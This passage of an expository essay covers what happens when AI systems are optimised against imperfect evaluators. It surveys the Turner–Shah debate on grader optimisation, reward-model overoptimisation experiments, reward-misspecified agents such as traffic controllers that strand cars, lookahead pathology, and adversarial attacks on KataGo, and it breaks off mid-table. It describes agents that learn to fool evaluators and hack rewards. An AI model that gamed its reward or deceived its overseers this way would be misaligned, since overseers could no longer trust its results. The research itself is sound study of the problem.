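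Turner also relies on the fact that realistic agents consider only a few plans. Shah answers that it matters how the agent generated those plans. Picking the best of three random plans is very weak selection, about 0.4 nats. But if training has led the agent to think readily of plans that an untrained agent would produce one time in a million, training has already applied nearly 14 nats of selection before the agent compares any plans. If that training favoured the wrong thing, considering only a few plans won't help.

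The evaluator only has to be good enough that the particular agent it faces can't exploit its errors. In Armstrong's example, inspectors whom one world in 10¹²⁰ can seduce are safe with an agent that searches only 10¹¹⁰ worlds. Shah would also give the evaluator much more than a finished plan. A person shown only an instruction to synthesise a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond can hardly tell whether it is dangerous. An evaluator that also sees the reasoning behind the plan, or even the agent's whole training history, has a far better chance. A good evaluator would also refuse plans in which the agent becomes much more intelligent while the evaluator stays as it is.

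Turner's pseudocode for a diamond-valuing agent sharpened the disagreement. The agent starts with an empty plan and generates five possible changes to it. It predicts the results, accepts a change if it expects more diamonds, and repeats this until it finds no improvement. Shah said that this looked like an actor and an evaluator under other names. Turner answered that a grader optimiser would use its world model to predict the diamond-evaluator's output, whereas this agent predicts how many diamonds there will be. He added that the two agents would come up with different plans, because an agent trained to get high evaluator outputs learns tricks for fooling evaluators, while one rewarded for diamonds learns about diamonds.

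Shah accepted that training history matters, but said that one then has to compare the histories, which the story of the two boys does not do. Turner admitted that he had no exact definition of a grader optimiser and was relying on examples. This is a weakness because he wants to rule out a whole family of proposals, including agents that act on a human overseer's approval, and without a definition it is hard to tell which proposals belong to that family.

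### One problem or two

One of Turner's defenders argued that fewer things have to go right with value-child. The designers of a grader optimiser must make the agent care about the evaluator's score and also build an evaluator that the agent can't exploit, whereas the designers of value-child need only make it care about diamonds. If it does, it will use its own intelligence to avoid fooling itself and to keep others from fooling it.

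Shah regards the two tasks as versions of the deeper problem of judging an AI's plans accurately. He argues that trainers need to solve this problem to avoid rewarding the wrong thoughts and instilling the wrong values, and that once they can, they already have a sound evaluator. He called the argument loose and said its weak point is that an 80% solution to the judging problem might be enough to instil decent values, while an evaluator under attack might need one better than 99%.

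That gap is the best argument for Turner's side. A trainer's occasional mistakes reach an agent only as often as they occur, but an agent that aims at the score searches for them and needs to find only one. Not aiming at the score is less of an advantage if the mistakes follow a pattern, as in the example of the 10,000 rewards, because an agent can learn the pattern without looking for it.

Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator is somewhat more intelligent. He argued that the common assumption that checking a plan is easier than devising one fails when the planner knows how the checker works and designs the plan to get past it. He also considered it wasteful to build a system in which one part spends its effort trying to deceive another. The percentages are his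 personal judgement, and neither man had experimental evidence.

### By whose standard an agent corrects itself

A capable agent can notice that its judgement is unreliable and take precautions. Whether these precautions repair the evaluator depends on what the agent counts as a mistake.

Turner accepts that value-child can make mistakes. One correspondent imagined the boy reading a popular book on neuroscience, asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him work harder, and dying from the operation. Turner agreed that this could happen and that it would be an overestimate like any other, but pointed out that the boy hadn't searched for a plan he would overestimate. An intelligent agent would want to avoid such errors and would get better at avoiding them. Some optimizer's curse remains, but Turner expects it to be mild if the agent avoids plans it knows it would misjudge.

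Another critic asked who decides what counts as an error. Suppose a programmer wants diamonds, and the AI's idea of a diamond differs slightly from the programmer's. The AI finds a brilliant and unexpected way to make a great many things it regards as diamonds. The programmer sees this as an exploit, but the AI sees it as a success, and reflection only confirms its view. The planner still conflicts with the person it should serve, even though the description of the agent no longer mentions that person.

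The two sides are addressing different parts of the error, which was divided in the discussion of Arbital's treatment of the problem as X = (U − T) + (T − V). Here T is the standard that training has actually given the agent. Turner is right that a reflective agent has no motive to enlarge U − T, its error in applying that standard. But it also has no reason to reduce T − V, the part that worries Shah and the other critic. Turner answered that a difference in values need not be hostile. A child who likes mocha isn't searching for ways to frustrate a parent who likes latte. That is fair when the differences are small and resources are plentiful. But Turner himself accepts that a superintelligence that cares about paperclips and not about people would kill everyone, and that small changes in the strength of a value can sometimes change behaviour abruptly.

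Even the concept an AI values may be vague. Shah describes an AI that already values diamonds and finds a cheaper process that leaves some impurities in the stones. It has so many factories that a saving of 0.001% is worthwhile, but it must first study its own concept of a diamond to decide how much impurity is too much. Its search for efficiency keeps producing cases that test the concept's limits. Shah sees little difference between this and an evaluator that needs defending against an actor. Turner replies that the AI wants a correct answer here, while a grader optimiser would want a favourable one.

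Another participant said that the more plans he considers, the more likely he is to find an unusually good one, but also one that fools him. He could improve his judgement or limit his search, but he asked how he could measure improvement without a description of his ideal values to check his judgement against. He also asked whether it still makes sense to say that he isn't a grader optimiser if he searches widely enough. Turner answered the second question with a test in which an agent is offered the plan it would rate highest out of all possible plans. A grader optimiser would want to carry it out at once, while a person who values good results would be wary of it and might look at it out of curiosity, but wouldn't act on it.

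It is uncertain how long such wariness would last. One critic expects it only at an early stage, arguing that people begin with a jumble of inclinations, but some work out what these seem to be for and then pursue that directly. A kind person might condense "don't kill", "cheer people up" and "be a good friend" into a single theory of welfare, and then do terrible things in its name. A superintelligence might do the same with its own values, and would then have an explicit goal to maximise. A defender of Turner replied that people who adopt such theories seldom give up their earlier habits, and that an agent with many values would see the danger of replacing them with one formula. This disagreement is about how minds plan, so a thought experiment can't settle it.

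Later exchanges narrowed the dispute but did not end it. In December 2022 Turner clarified that by grader optimisation he meant a design in which the evaluator's output is the main or only thing the agent optimises, not every design that contains an evaluator. When he later reread the essay, he still thought well of it, called it a "medium-sized insight", and suggested that it might eventually apply to agents built from language models.

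Shah and the defender who had counted the tasks agreed that neither design was obviously more promising, though the defender still leaned towards value-child. Both thought that being able to read an AI's reasons for its decisions would help with either design. Shah said that if he had to choose, he would take the agent that aims at approval, because people don't yet know which values they want to instil. They could instead have the agent follow a process they already trust, such as doing only scientific research or helping them work out what they want.

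## Controlled experiments: optimising harder against an imperfect reward

Turner and Shah had no experiments to cite. Such experiments need the true value of a huge number of outputs, and paying people to judge them all would cost too much. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They treated the gold model's score for an answer as its true value V, and trained a smaller reward model, the proxy, on the gold model's judgements to supply the score U. They then optimised a language model against the proxy and tracked how the gold score changed as they optimised harder.

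The gold model had 6 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and the proxies trained on 90,000 of these judgements.

One of the test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a small proxy gave its highest score, 0.23, to "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of a hundred, it gave its highest score, 0.90, to a sentence about a tornado, which had a gold score of −0.34. Results for a single question vary erratically, so Gao and colleagues averaged over many questions, and the averages followed smooth curves.

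### The rise and fall of true value

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, and set V to zero for that model's average answer. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit their results:

best-of-N: V = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: V = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The term αd is how much V would rise if the proxy did not get worse under harder optimisation. If scores followed a bell curve, this gain would grow in proportion to d, because the highest of N draws lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average, and log N is close to the KL divergence. The term with β is the loss, which starts small and eventually exceeds the gain.

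For best-of-N, V peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β), and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, V peaks at a KL divergence of 4 nats (about 150 candidates) and returns to zero at 16 nats (about 24 million candidates). For reinforcement learning, V peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

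Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 candidates, and the formula predicted the new results well. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right at very small distances, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted the data or extrapolated less well.

Independent bell-curve noise in the proxy's scores can't explain the fall, since V would then keep rising. Gao and colleagues think such noise reduces α. They attribute most of the β term to extremal effects, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Their interpretation is reasonable, but they did not test the two causes separately. Both formulas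 also make V fall without limit as d grows, but curves fitted over a limited range don't justify that conclusion.

A similar rise and fall occurs with methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts on the answers as a stand-in for true value. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the evidence for a rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for the formula's logarithm.

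### Better proxies

Gao and colleagues found that β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, while for reinforcement learning α hardly changed. With a larger proxy, V therefore climbed for longer and peaked higher. More data also helped, but only above around 2,000 comparisons, below which proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. Training four times on the same comparisons made no difference to the gold score, while adding new ones to make the dataset four times as large improved it substantially.

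A penalty for KL divergence kept the language model closer to its starting point, but at any given distance V was no higher than without the penalty. The developers could have got the same benefit by stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Another option is to collect fresh judgements during training and retrain the proxy on them. If a run covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new proxy for each, the reinforcement-learning formula implies that V ends up βd·log k higher than with a single proxy. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same across stages and that the distances add up. Retraining would undo part of the loss from β but none of the loss from ordinary noise.

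### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule linking the curves to the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If the proxy learns from M comparisons and the optimised model may move at most K nats from the original, the achievable gain in V grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K}).

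The smaller of log M and K limits the gain, so it doesn't help to add optimisation once K exceeds log M, or data while K is below log M.

They derive this from a simple model. Each possible response has a true value drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and each response has a probability p of being a relevant answer to a given prompt. A comparison reveals which of two responses is better. They prove that no method of using the data can gain more than

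σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

over the average response.

K limits the gain even for someone who knows every true value. Moving K nats is about as selective as taking the best of e^K responses, and the best of that many draws from a bell curve is about √(2K) standard deviations above the average. More exactly, for any positive t, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

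The limit from M applies however far one may move. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. The best possible choice is therefore the best of the 2pM, which again lies about √(2 log(2pM)) standard deviations above the average.

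Aouad and colleagues also show how to come close to the bound. They compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which gives a full ranking. The logarithm of √M is half that of M, so for large budgets the gain is at least the bound divided by about √2. The same law holds when comparisons are noisy, because each response is compared many times and the noise averages out.

The useful optimisation budget grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. It is about log(pM), so doubling it means squaring pM. The table uses p = 1 and ignores the factor of 2 inside the logarithm.

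| Comparisons M | Useful budget K, in nats | Limit on the gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 3.7 |
| 1 million | 13.8 | 5.3 |
| 1 trillion | 27.6 | 7.4 |

A developer with 1,000 comparisons needs a million to double the useful budget, which raises the limit on the gain by only 41%. Doubling that limit takes a trillion comparisons. If only one response in a hundred is relevant to a given prompt, 100,000 comparisons are only as useful as 1,000 fully relevant ones, and doubling the budget takes 100 million.

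To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts on subjects such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. The researchers paired the responses, which gave 300 comparisons per prompt and 300,000 in all. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used each one to choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score at any N.

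With exact labels, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. For the smallest proxy under best-of-N, it explained 99.2%, compared with 80% for a curve in √M and 57% for a straight line in M. When the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the curve explained about 95% to 96%. They got similar results when they replaced best-of-N with a method that makes responses with higher proxy scores more likely.

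The fit is good evidence that returns to data diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the square root. A curve in log M without the square root explained 99.0% for the smallest proxy with exact labels, and did very slightly better than the proposed law with noisy labels. For the two larger proxies, the square root fit better when the labels were exact. The curves are hard to tell apart because M ranges from 600 to 300,000, which is just under one doubling of log M.

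The experiment also differs from the theory. In the theory, a comparison gives no information about any response outside it, but every test prompt in the experiment was new, so the proxies could succeed only by generalising from the responses they had seen to others. Aouad and colleagues let p stand loosely for how well the data generalise, but their model doesn't explain how generalisation works. On the four prompts they examined closely, the gold scores also didn't follow bell curves. All four distributions had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones.

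The law describes how high V peaks, not whether it then falls or levels off. In the theory, V can level off only if the proxy's score equals the average true value given the data. Bayesian correction produces such a score when the prior and error model are right. Nothing guaranteed this for Gao's proxies, and V fell. More data raises the peak in either case, but the damage from searching past it depends on how well the proxy's score accounts for uncertainty about the true value.

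### When more candidates make the answer worse

Best-of-N is simple enough for researchers to work out what happens past the peak. Suppose we rank a model's answers by proxy score, and let v(u) be the average true value of answers at rank u, where u runs from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. Best-of-N chooses rank u with density N·u^(N−1), so the average true value of the chosen answer is

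∫ v(u)·N·u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

For example, if v(u) = u − u²⁰, true value rises with proxy rank for most answers, peaks at a rank of about 0.85, and falls to zero at the top. The integral is N/(N+1) − N/(N+20).

| Candidates N | Average true value of the chosen answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 |

With twenty candidates, the choice is no better than a random answer, and with a thousand it is nearly worthless.

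*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to show that such a rise and fall must occur when v rises with rank among the lowest-scoring answers and falls among the highest-scoring ones. For large N only the top of the ranking matters, so as N grows, V must eventually move in the same direction as v does there.

They also state a theorem that V can change direction at most once as N grows, for any true value that is bounded and never negative, but this is too general. Suppose the bottom half of answers are worth 0, the next 40% are worth 1, those between the top 10% and the top 0.1% are worth 0, and the top 0.1% are worth 1. The average value then rises to 0.61 at N = 3, falls to 0.05 at around N = 45 and rises to 0.99 at N = 5,000. The claim holds if v has a single peak. A fall in V therefore shows that harder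 search has started to do damage, but V will keep falling only if the answers further up the ranking are no better.

Khalaf and colleagues turn their analysis into a method called HedgeTune, which looks for the N at which one more candidate stops helping. It needs true scores for a sample of answers, perhaps from a judge too expensive for everyday use. From these it estimates v and solves

∫ v(u)·(1 + N·ln u)·u^(N−1) du = 0.

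In the example with u²⁰, the solution is √20, or about 4.5 candidates. HedgeTune can also tune a softer form of best-of-N, which draws N answers and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(λ × proxy score). At λ = 0 all N answers are equally likely to be picked, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. HedgeTune stops raising λ when higher proxy scores no longer correlate with higher true value among the answers being picked.

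In one experiment, the researchers took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and reversed the proxy's ranking among the top few per cent. When the reversal affected the top 5%, tuning λ gave about 10% more true value than ordinary best-of-N with around 50 or more candidates. They also trained small proxies on the judgements of a gold model, as Gao and colleagues had done. In the runs where V rose and then fell, HedgeTune found the peak. Where the proxy conflicted with the gold model from the start, it was best not to optimise at all. The method can prevent the loss from searching too hard, but it can't raise V above the peak that the proxy allows, and it needs true scores for the answers that a harder search would choose.

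### Correct answers against wrong ones

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studies best-of-N on problems whose answers are either right or wrong, as many are in mathematics and programming. It compares the highest-scoring correct answer with the highest-scoring wrong one, and best-of-N succeeds when the correct answer scores higher. If a model answers correctly with probability p, then N attempts contain about pN correct answers and (1 − p)N wrong ones.

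Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve. The highest score among m candidates from a group is roughly the group's average plus √(2 log m) standard deviations. With few candidates, the group with the higher average usually contains the highest score. As m grows, √(2 log m) becomes large, and the highest score comes from the group with the wider spread.

| Higher average score | Wider spread of scores | Accuracy as N grows |
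|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Correct answers | Rises towards 100% |
| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls towards 0 |
| Wrong answers | Correct answers | Falls, then rises towards 100% |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls towards 0 |

Best-of-N therefore keeps improving if the scores of correct answers have both a higher average and a wider spread than those of wrong answers. With a perfect checker, it fails only when all N attempts are wrong, and the probability of that, (1 − p)^N, shrinks exponentially. With an imperfect evaluator, the failure rate shrinks more slowly, as a power of N. If the spread for correct answers is 1.5 times that for wrong ones, ten times as many candidates cut the failure rate roughly eighteenfold, ignoring slower-changing factors.

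In the second row of the table, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

N = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ),

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the scores, and the subscripts stand for correct and wrong. Suppose correct answers score 3 points higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 2, the formula gives 90 candidates, but if it is 1.5, the formula gives 66 million. A modest change in the evaluator can thus move the turning point from a number that anyone might try to one that nobody would.

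The formula is only a rough guide, because √(2 log m) overstates the highest of a moderate number of draws. In the first case, where half the answers are correct, the two maxima actually meet at about 900 candidates, and accuracy has dropped to about half by then.

This analysis explains where Khalaf's condition comes from. When V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, v is the chance that an answer with a given score is correct. The earlier example had equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, with standard deviations of 1 for correct answers and 2 for wrong ones, and wrong answers averaged 0. There, an answer is correct 2% of the time if it scores 0, 90% if it scores 4, and 2% if it scores 8. Whenever wrong answers have the wider spread, the logarithm of the odds of being correct is a quadratic in the score that opens downwards, so v has a single peak and V rises and falls at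 most once. If correct answers have the wider spread, the quadratic opens upwards and the very highest scores nearly always belong to correct answers.

All the scores in this example have light tails, but V can still fall to zero because the worse options have more variable errors, as in the raffle.

Yano and colleagues tested this on 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers each and six reward models as evaluators. Correct answers had the higher average score in 89% of cases. In 71% of cases, correct answers had the higher average but wrong answers had the wider spread, which is the condition for accuracy to eventually fall. Harder search still helped overall. With one 8-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy rose from 33.5% at 32 candidates to 39.5% at 8,192. On the subset of problems where overoptimisation occurred, accuracy fell from 15.7% to 4.9%.

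The turning point is probably far beyond 8,192 candidates for many of the 71%, because it is so sensitive to the difference in spread. The spread is also an imperfect guide because it counts low scores as well as high ones. On a set of school mathematics problems, wrong answers had a longer tail of low scores than of high ones with all six reward models, and the search never selects low-scoring wrong answers. The condition for an eventual fall is therefore a poor predictor of what happens at any particular number of candidates, and the average can rise even while the search makes results worse on some problems.

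Their remedy needs no true scores. It fits two bell curves to the scores of the answers drawn so far and assumes that the curve with the higher average belongs to the correct answers. If the other curve is wider, the method stops drawing answers at the estimated turning point. With a budget of 8,192 candidates, this saved 21% to 32% of the samples for four of the reward models, and overall accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. On the problems with overoptimisation, it raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 4.9% to 8.6%, still well below the 15.7% it had reached with 32 candidates. HedgeTune needs true scores, but it can estimate any shape of v instead of assuming one as this method does.

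### More capable agents

In these experiments, researchers increased optimisation pressure by drawing more candidates or training for longer. A separate question is whether a more capable agent does more damage with the same imperfect score. Gao and colleagues briefly tested this by comparing language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less from optimisation because its answers were better to begin with, but the KL divergence at which V peaked and the gap between U and V were almost the same for both models. Because the comparison covers only two sizes, it is weak evidence that capability makes no difference.

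An older study found that it often does. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents by reinforcement learning to control traffic, set restrictions in an epidemic, give insulin to a diabetic patient and play a video game. They wrote nine flawed rewards for these tasks, each paired with a true reward. They varied capability mainly by changing the size of the agent's network, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. They also trained some agents for longer, let some choose their actions more precisely and gave some better information about their surroundings.

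With five of the nine flawed rewards, larger agents scored worse on the true reward. In four of those five, the drop was abrupt and came with a new kind of behaviour. In one traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. People wanted short journeys, but the reward measured the average speed of the cars. Small agents merged their cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents above a certain size stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. The many cars already on the motorway then drove faster, so the average speed rose even though the passengers in the stopped cars were stuck on the slip road.

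The epidemic task shows a milder conflict. The true reward covered health, the economy and the political damage from restrictions, but the flawed reward left out the political damage. Larger agents imposed restrictions sooner, before the public could see many people falling ill. Acting early kept hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, which served the health and economic aims well, but it would have been unpopular.

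With the other four rewards, using a larger network did not lower the true reward. In the video game, for example, the researchers rewarded an agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and took the game's own score as the true reward. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and earned more points by passing checkpoints. But the result depended on how the researchers measured capability. With another reward for the same game, which penalised jerky movement too lightly, a larger network did not lower the true reward, but longer training first raised it and then lowered it.

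Pan and colleagues chose their rewards to study flaws, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. The abrupt changes are more informative, because someone who had tested only the smaller traffic agents would have seen them merging normally and had no trend to extrapolate. The flawed and true rewards were also positively correlated in most of the tasks, even under the trained agents' behaviour, so measuring the correlation in advance would have given little protection. Pan and colleagues then tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent, but each detector performed close to chance on at least one task.

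### The limits of the gold model

A gold model is an imperfect measure of what people want. Gao and colleagues' experiments capture the difference between the proxy and the gold model, but not between the gold model and what people want. When their small proxy chose from 30,000 answers to the riddle about holes and water, it picked a description of a pothole. The gold model scored this 0.55, higher than "A sponge", so an experiment that treats the gold score as the truth has to count the pothole answer as an improvement.

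The proxy and gold models may also make the same mistakes. Gao and colleagues built both from the same family of language models, and they warn that reward models may be substantially correlated. If both overrate confident nonsense, optimisation will produce more of it and the experiment will show no loss. The measured fall in V could then be smaller than the fall in what people want. Yano's and Pan's experiments avoid this problem because a mathematical answer is right or wrong and a simulator can compute the true reward exactly, but this limits them to tasks whose true value is easy to define.

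The optimisation pressures were also small. Best-of-N reached at most about 10 nats, whereas Armstrong's hypothetical search for an acceptable world would take 230. Reinforcement learning moves a model further, but its distances are not comparable with those of best-of-N. Nobody has tested whether the fitted curves hold as far as 230 nats.

The language models that Gao and colleagues used also weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. The researchers say their formulas may break down once models can do this, so they advise caution in extrapolating. Pan's traffic agents changed suddenly in a similar way without deliberate manipulation, because a larger network could learn a strategy that a smaller one had missed.

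## Experiments with search: game players, translators and planners

Best-of-N relies on chance to produce a high-scoring answer. Many AI systems instead build their options piece by piece and use the score to decide which pieces to pursue, so they reach high-scoring options much faster than random sampling. A planning agent would probably work this way too. In translation, board games and robot control, researchers have measured how real performance changes as such systems search more.

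### Searching for the highest-scoring translation

A neural translation program uses a network to estimate the probability of each next word, given the original sentence and the words translated so far. A translation's score U is the logarithm of its total probability. Its true value V is its quality. Researchers often estimate quality with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

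No program can check every possible translation, because there are more possible translations of up to twenty words than atoms in the observable universe. Most programs use beam search, which builds translations from left to right and keeps only the few highest-scoring beginnings at each step. A wider beam keeps more beginnings and so applies more optimisation pressure.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, developed a search that is certain to find the translation a model scores highest, though it is too slow for everyday use. Adding a word always lowers a translation's probability, so the program can discard any beginning that already scores below the best complete translation it has found. They used this search to translate 2,169 English news sentences into German.

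| Search | Sentences where it missed the highest score | Empty translations | Quality (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable word at each step | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam of 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Complete search | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

The highest-scoring translation contained no words for more than half of the sentences, and for almost all sentences longer than about 40 tokens (words and word fragments). Ordinary translation programs worked well only because their searches were too weak to find the highest-scoring translation. Even a beam search of width 100 missed it for 53.6% of sentences, though at that width quality was already falling because the translations were getting too short.

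A good translation can have a lower probability than an empty one simply because it is longer. If the network gives each word of a good twenty-word translation a probability of one half, the whole translation has a probability of about one in a million. The empty translation consists only of a marker that ends the sentence, so it wins if the network gives that marker a probability of two in a million. Someone who sampled translations at random would seldom notice the problem. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) reports drawing 1,000 random translations of each sentence. On test data similar to the training data, between 7% and 29% of sentences produced an empty translation at least once, and usually only once.

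KL divergence doesn't reveal the problem either. The more probable an output is, the less a program diverges from its ordinary behaviour by always choosing it. Complete search finds the most probable translation, so it diverges less than beam search does, although its translations are far worse.

The network's training data contained no empty translations. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) attributes their high probability partly to label smoothing, a common training technique that lowers the probability of the correct word by about five percentage points at each step. If the network would otherwise be certain of every word, this makes a correct forty-word translation about eight times less probable. An empty translation has only one step, so it largely avoids this penalty.

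### Repairing the translation score

Most of the error concerns length. On about half of the test set, Stahlberg and Byrne forced the search to return translations as long as the human ones. Complete search then scored 37.9, compared with 37.0 for an ordinary beam of 10, so searching harder helped slightly when length was fixed. This isn't practical because it requires knowing the right length in advance. A common substitute is to divide the score by the length. This raised complete search from 27.2 to 36.4, which was still no better than the ordinary beam of 10. Forbidding very short translations worked badly. When the researchers required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the original sentence, the search produced a cluster that were only about a third to a half as long.

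Older translation programs, which used statistics of phrases instead of neural networks, generally improved with a wider beam. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) found that the best width for neural programs ranged from 4 to around 30, depending on the languages. Dividing each translation's score by its length usually moved the best width to between 30 and 50, but quality still dropped with wider beams.

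Better networks have reduced the problem but not removed it. Stahlberg and Byrne tested a stronger network, which gave its highest score to the empty translation for 25.8% of sentences, half the earlier share. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) and *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) describe complete searches of language models from the LLaMA family, which have more than ten times as many parameters as the earlier translation networks. The highest-scoring answer was still often empty, especially when the request was open-ended. When it wasn't empty, the highest-scoring answer from models trained to follow instructions was usually good.

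*Salute the Classic* (2024) reports that when a language model translated German into English, wider beams increased word overlap with the human translation but hardly affected agreement in meaning. Widening the beam is a much weaker test than a complete search, so this doesn't show that the flaw is gone. Together, the later results suggest that the score is a good guide among answers of reasonable length but is badly wrong about a few degenerate ones, which a complete search finds whenever they score highest.

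### How search strengthens Go programs

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program when researchers ran the experiments below, combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. For any position, the network suggests promising moves and estimates the chance of winning. The search starts from the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a position it hasn't examined. The network evaluates this position, and the program averages the result into its estimate for every earlier position on the path. Each repetition of this process is called a visit. After a set number of visits, the program plays the move that looks best.

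Go programs normally play much better with more visits, the simulated continuations they search before each move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated KataGo's strength on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Without search, KataGo played like a weak professional. Eight visits per move added about 325 points, and 512 added about 1,762. The larger gain put KataGo over 600 points above the best human and implies odds of about 25,000 to 1 against the same network without search. Strength rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of visits.

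In simpler games, extra search stops helping sooner. *AlphaDDA* (2021) describes a program of the same type that showed no noticeable improvement beyond about 40 simulations per move in Connect Four and about 200 in Othello, but did not get worse. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that extra search also strengthens agents trained by a newer method.

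### Games in which looking further ahead hurts

Search may not help when the evaluator makes mistakes. Nau (1980) proved in *Pathology on Game Trees* that in an infinite class of games, looking further ahead makes a program's choices increasingly random, unless it searches to the end of the game. The programs he studied use minimax. They evaluate the positions a certain number of moves ahead and work backwards, assuming each player chooses the move with the best value for that player.

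Take the simplest of Nau's games, in which each player always has two moves, and whenever the choice matters, one move keeps the win and the other gives it away. Suppose the evaluator tells won positions from lost ones correctly 90% of the time, its errors are independent, and the program breaks ties at random. Working the errors back through the tree gives these results:

| Moves the program looks ahead | Chance of choosing the winning move |
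|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 6 | 67% |
| 8 | 59% |
| 10 | 53% |

Each step backwards combines several unreliable values into one. As the program looks further ahead, both moves become more likely to end up with the same value, in which case it has to guess. The errors don't favour losing moves, so the program loses the benefit of its evaluator but does no worse than chance.

Nau noted that chess and checkers programs seemed to escape this effect. The usual explanation, according to *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008), is that neighbouring positions in real games tend to have similar values, which the early mathematical models left out. In *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010), however, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues found situations where looking ahead hurt in two chess endgames, a modified form of the board game kalah, and a sliding-tile puzzle.

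Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, showed that the method Go programs use can fail in a similar way. They generated artificial games with an adjustable critical rate, the chance that a move other than a designated best one turns a win into a loss. Programs that searched longer chose worse moves under every setting in the main experiments when the rate was 1, but almost never did when it was 0.5.

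They also proved that it can happen with a perfect evaluator, if the program spreads its visits so evenly that it averages good and bad continuations. The proof requires extreme exploration, but the experiments showed the effect with much less. Roughly 40% to 50% of the chess positions they sampled had a critical rate above 0.9. Chess programs still benefit from search, so a high critical rate can't be enough to cause the problem in practice.

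### Opponents that look for the evaluator's mistakes

Wang and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo. It played about a million games, mostly against fixed copies of KataGo, and could query KataGo's network while planning its moves. Training it took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The program wins by steering the game into an unusual kind of position that the network misjudges. For most of the game, the network typically predicts with over 99% confidence that KataGo will win, and the prediction often changes only a move before the decisive loss. The program is otherwise a poor player and loses to human amateurs.

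KataGo's developer responded by adding positions of this kind to the program's training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an opponent and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, a type that processes the board differently. They then trained new opponents against the defended programs. The table combines their results with those from Wang and colleagues and from *Beyond the Board*, the research organisation FAR.AI's summary of the work.

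| Program attacked | Visits per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | no search | 100% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 1 million | 82% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
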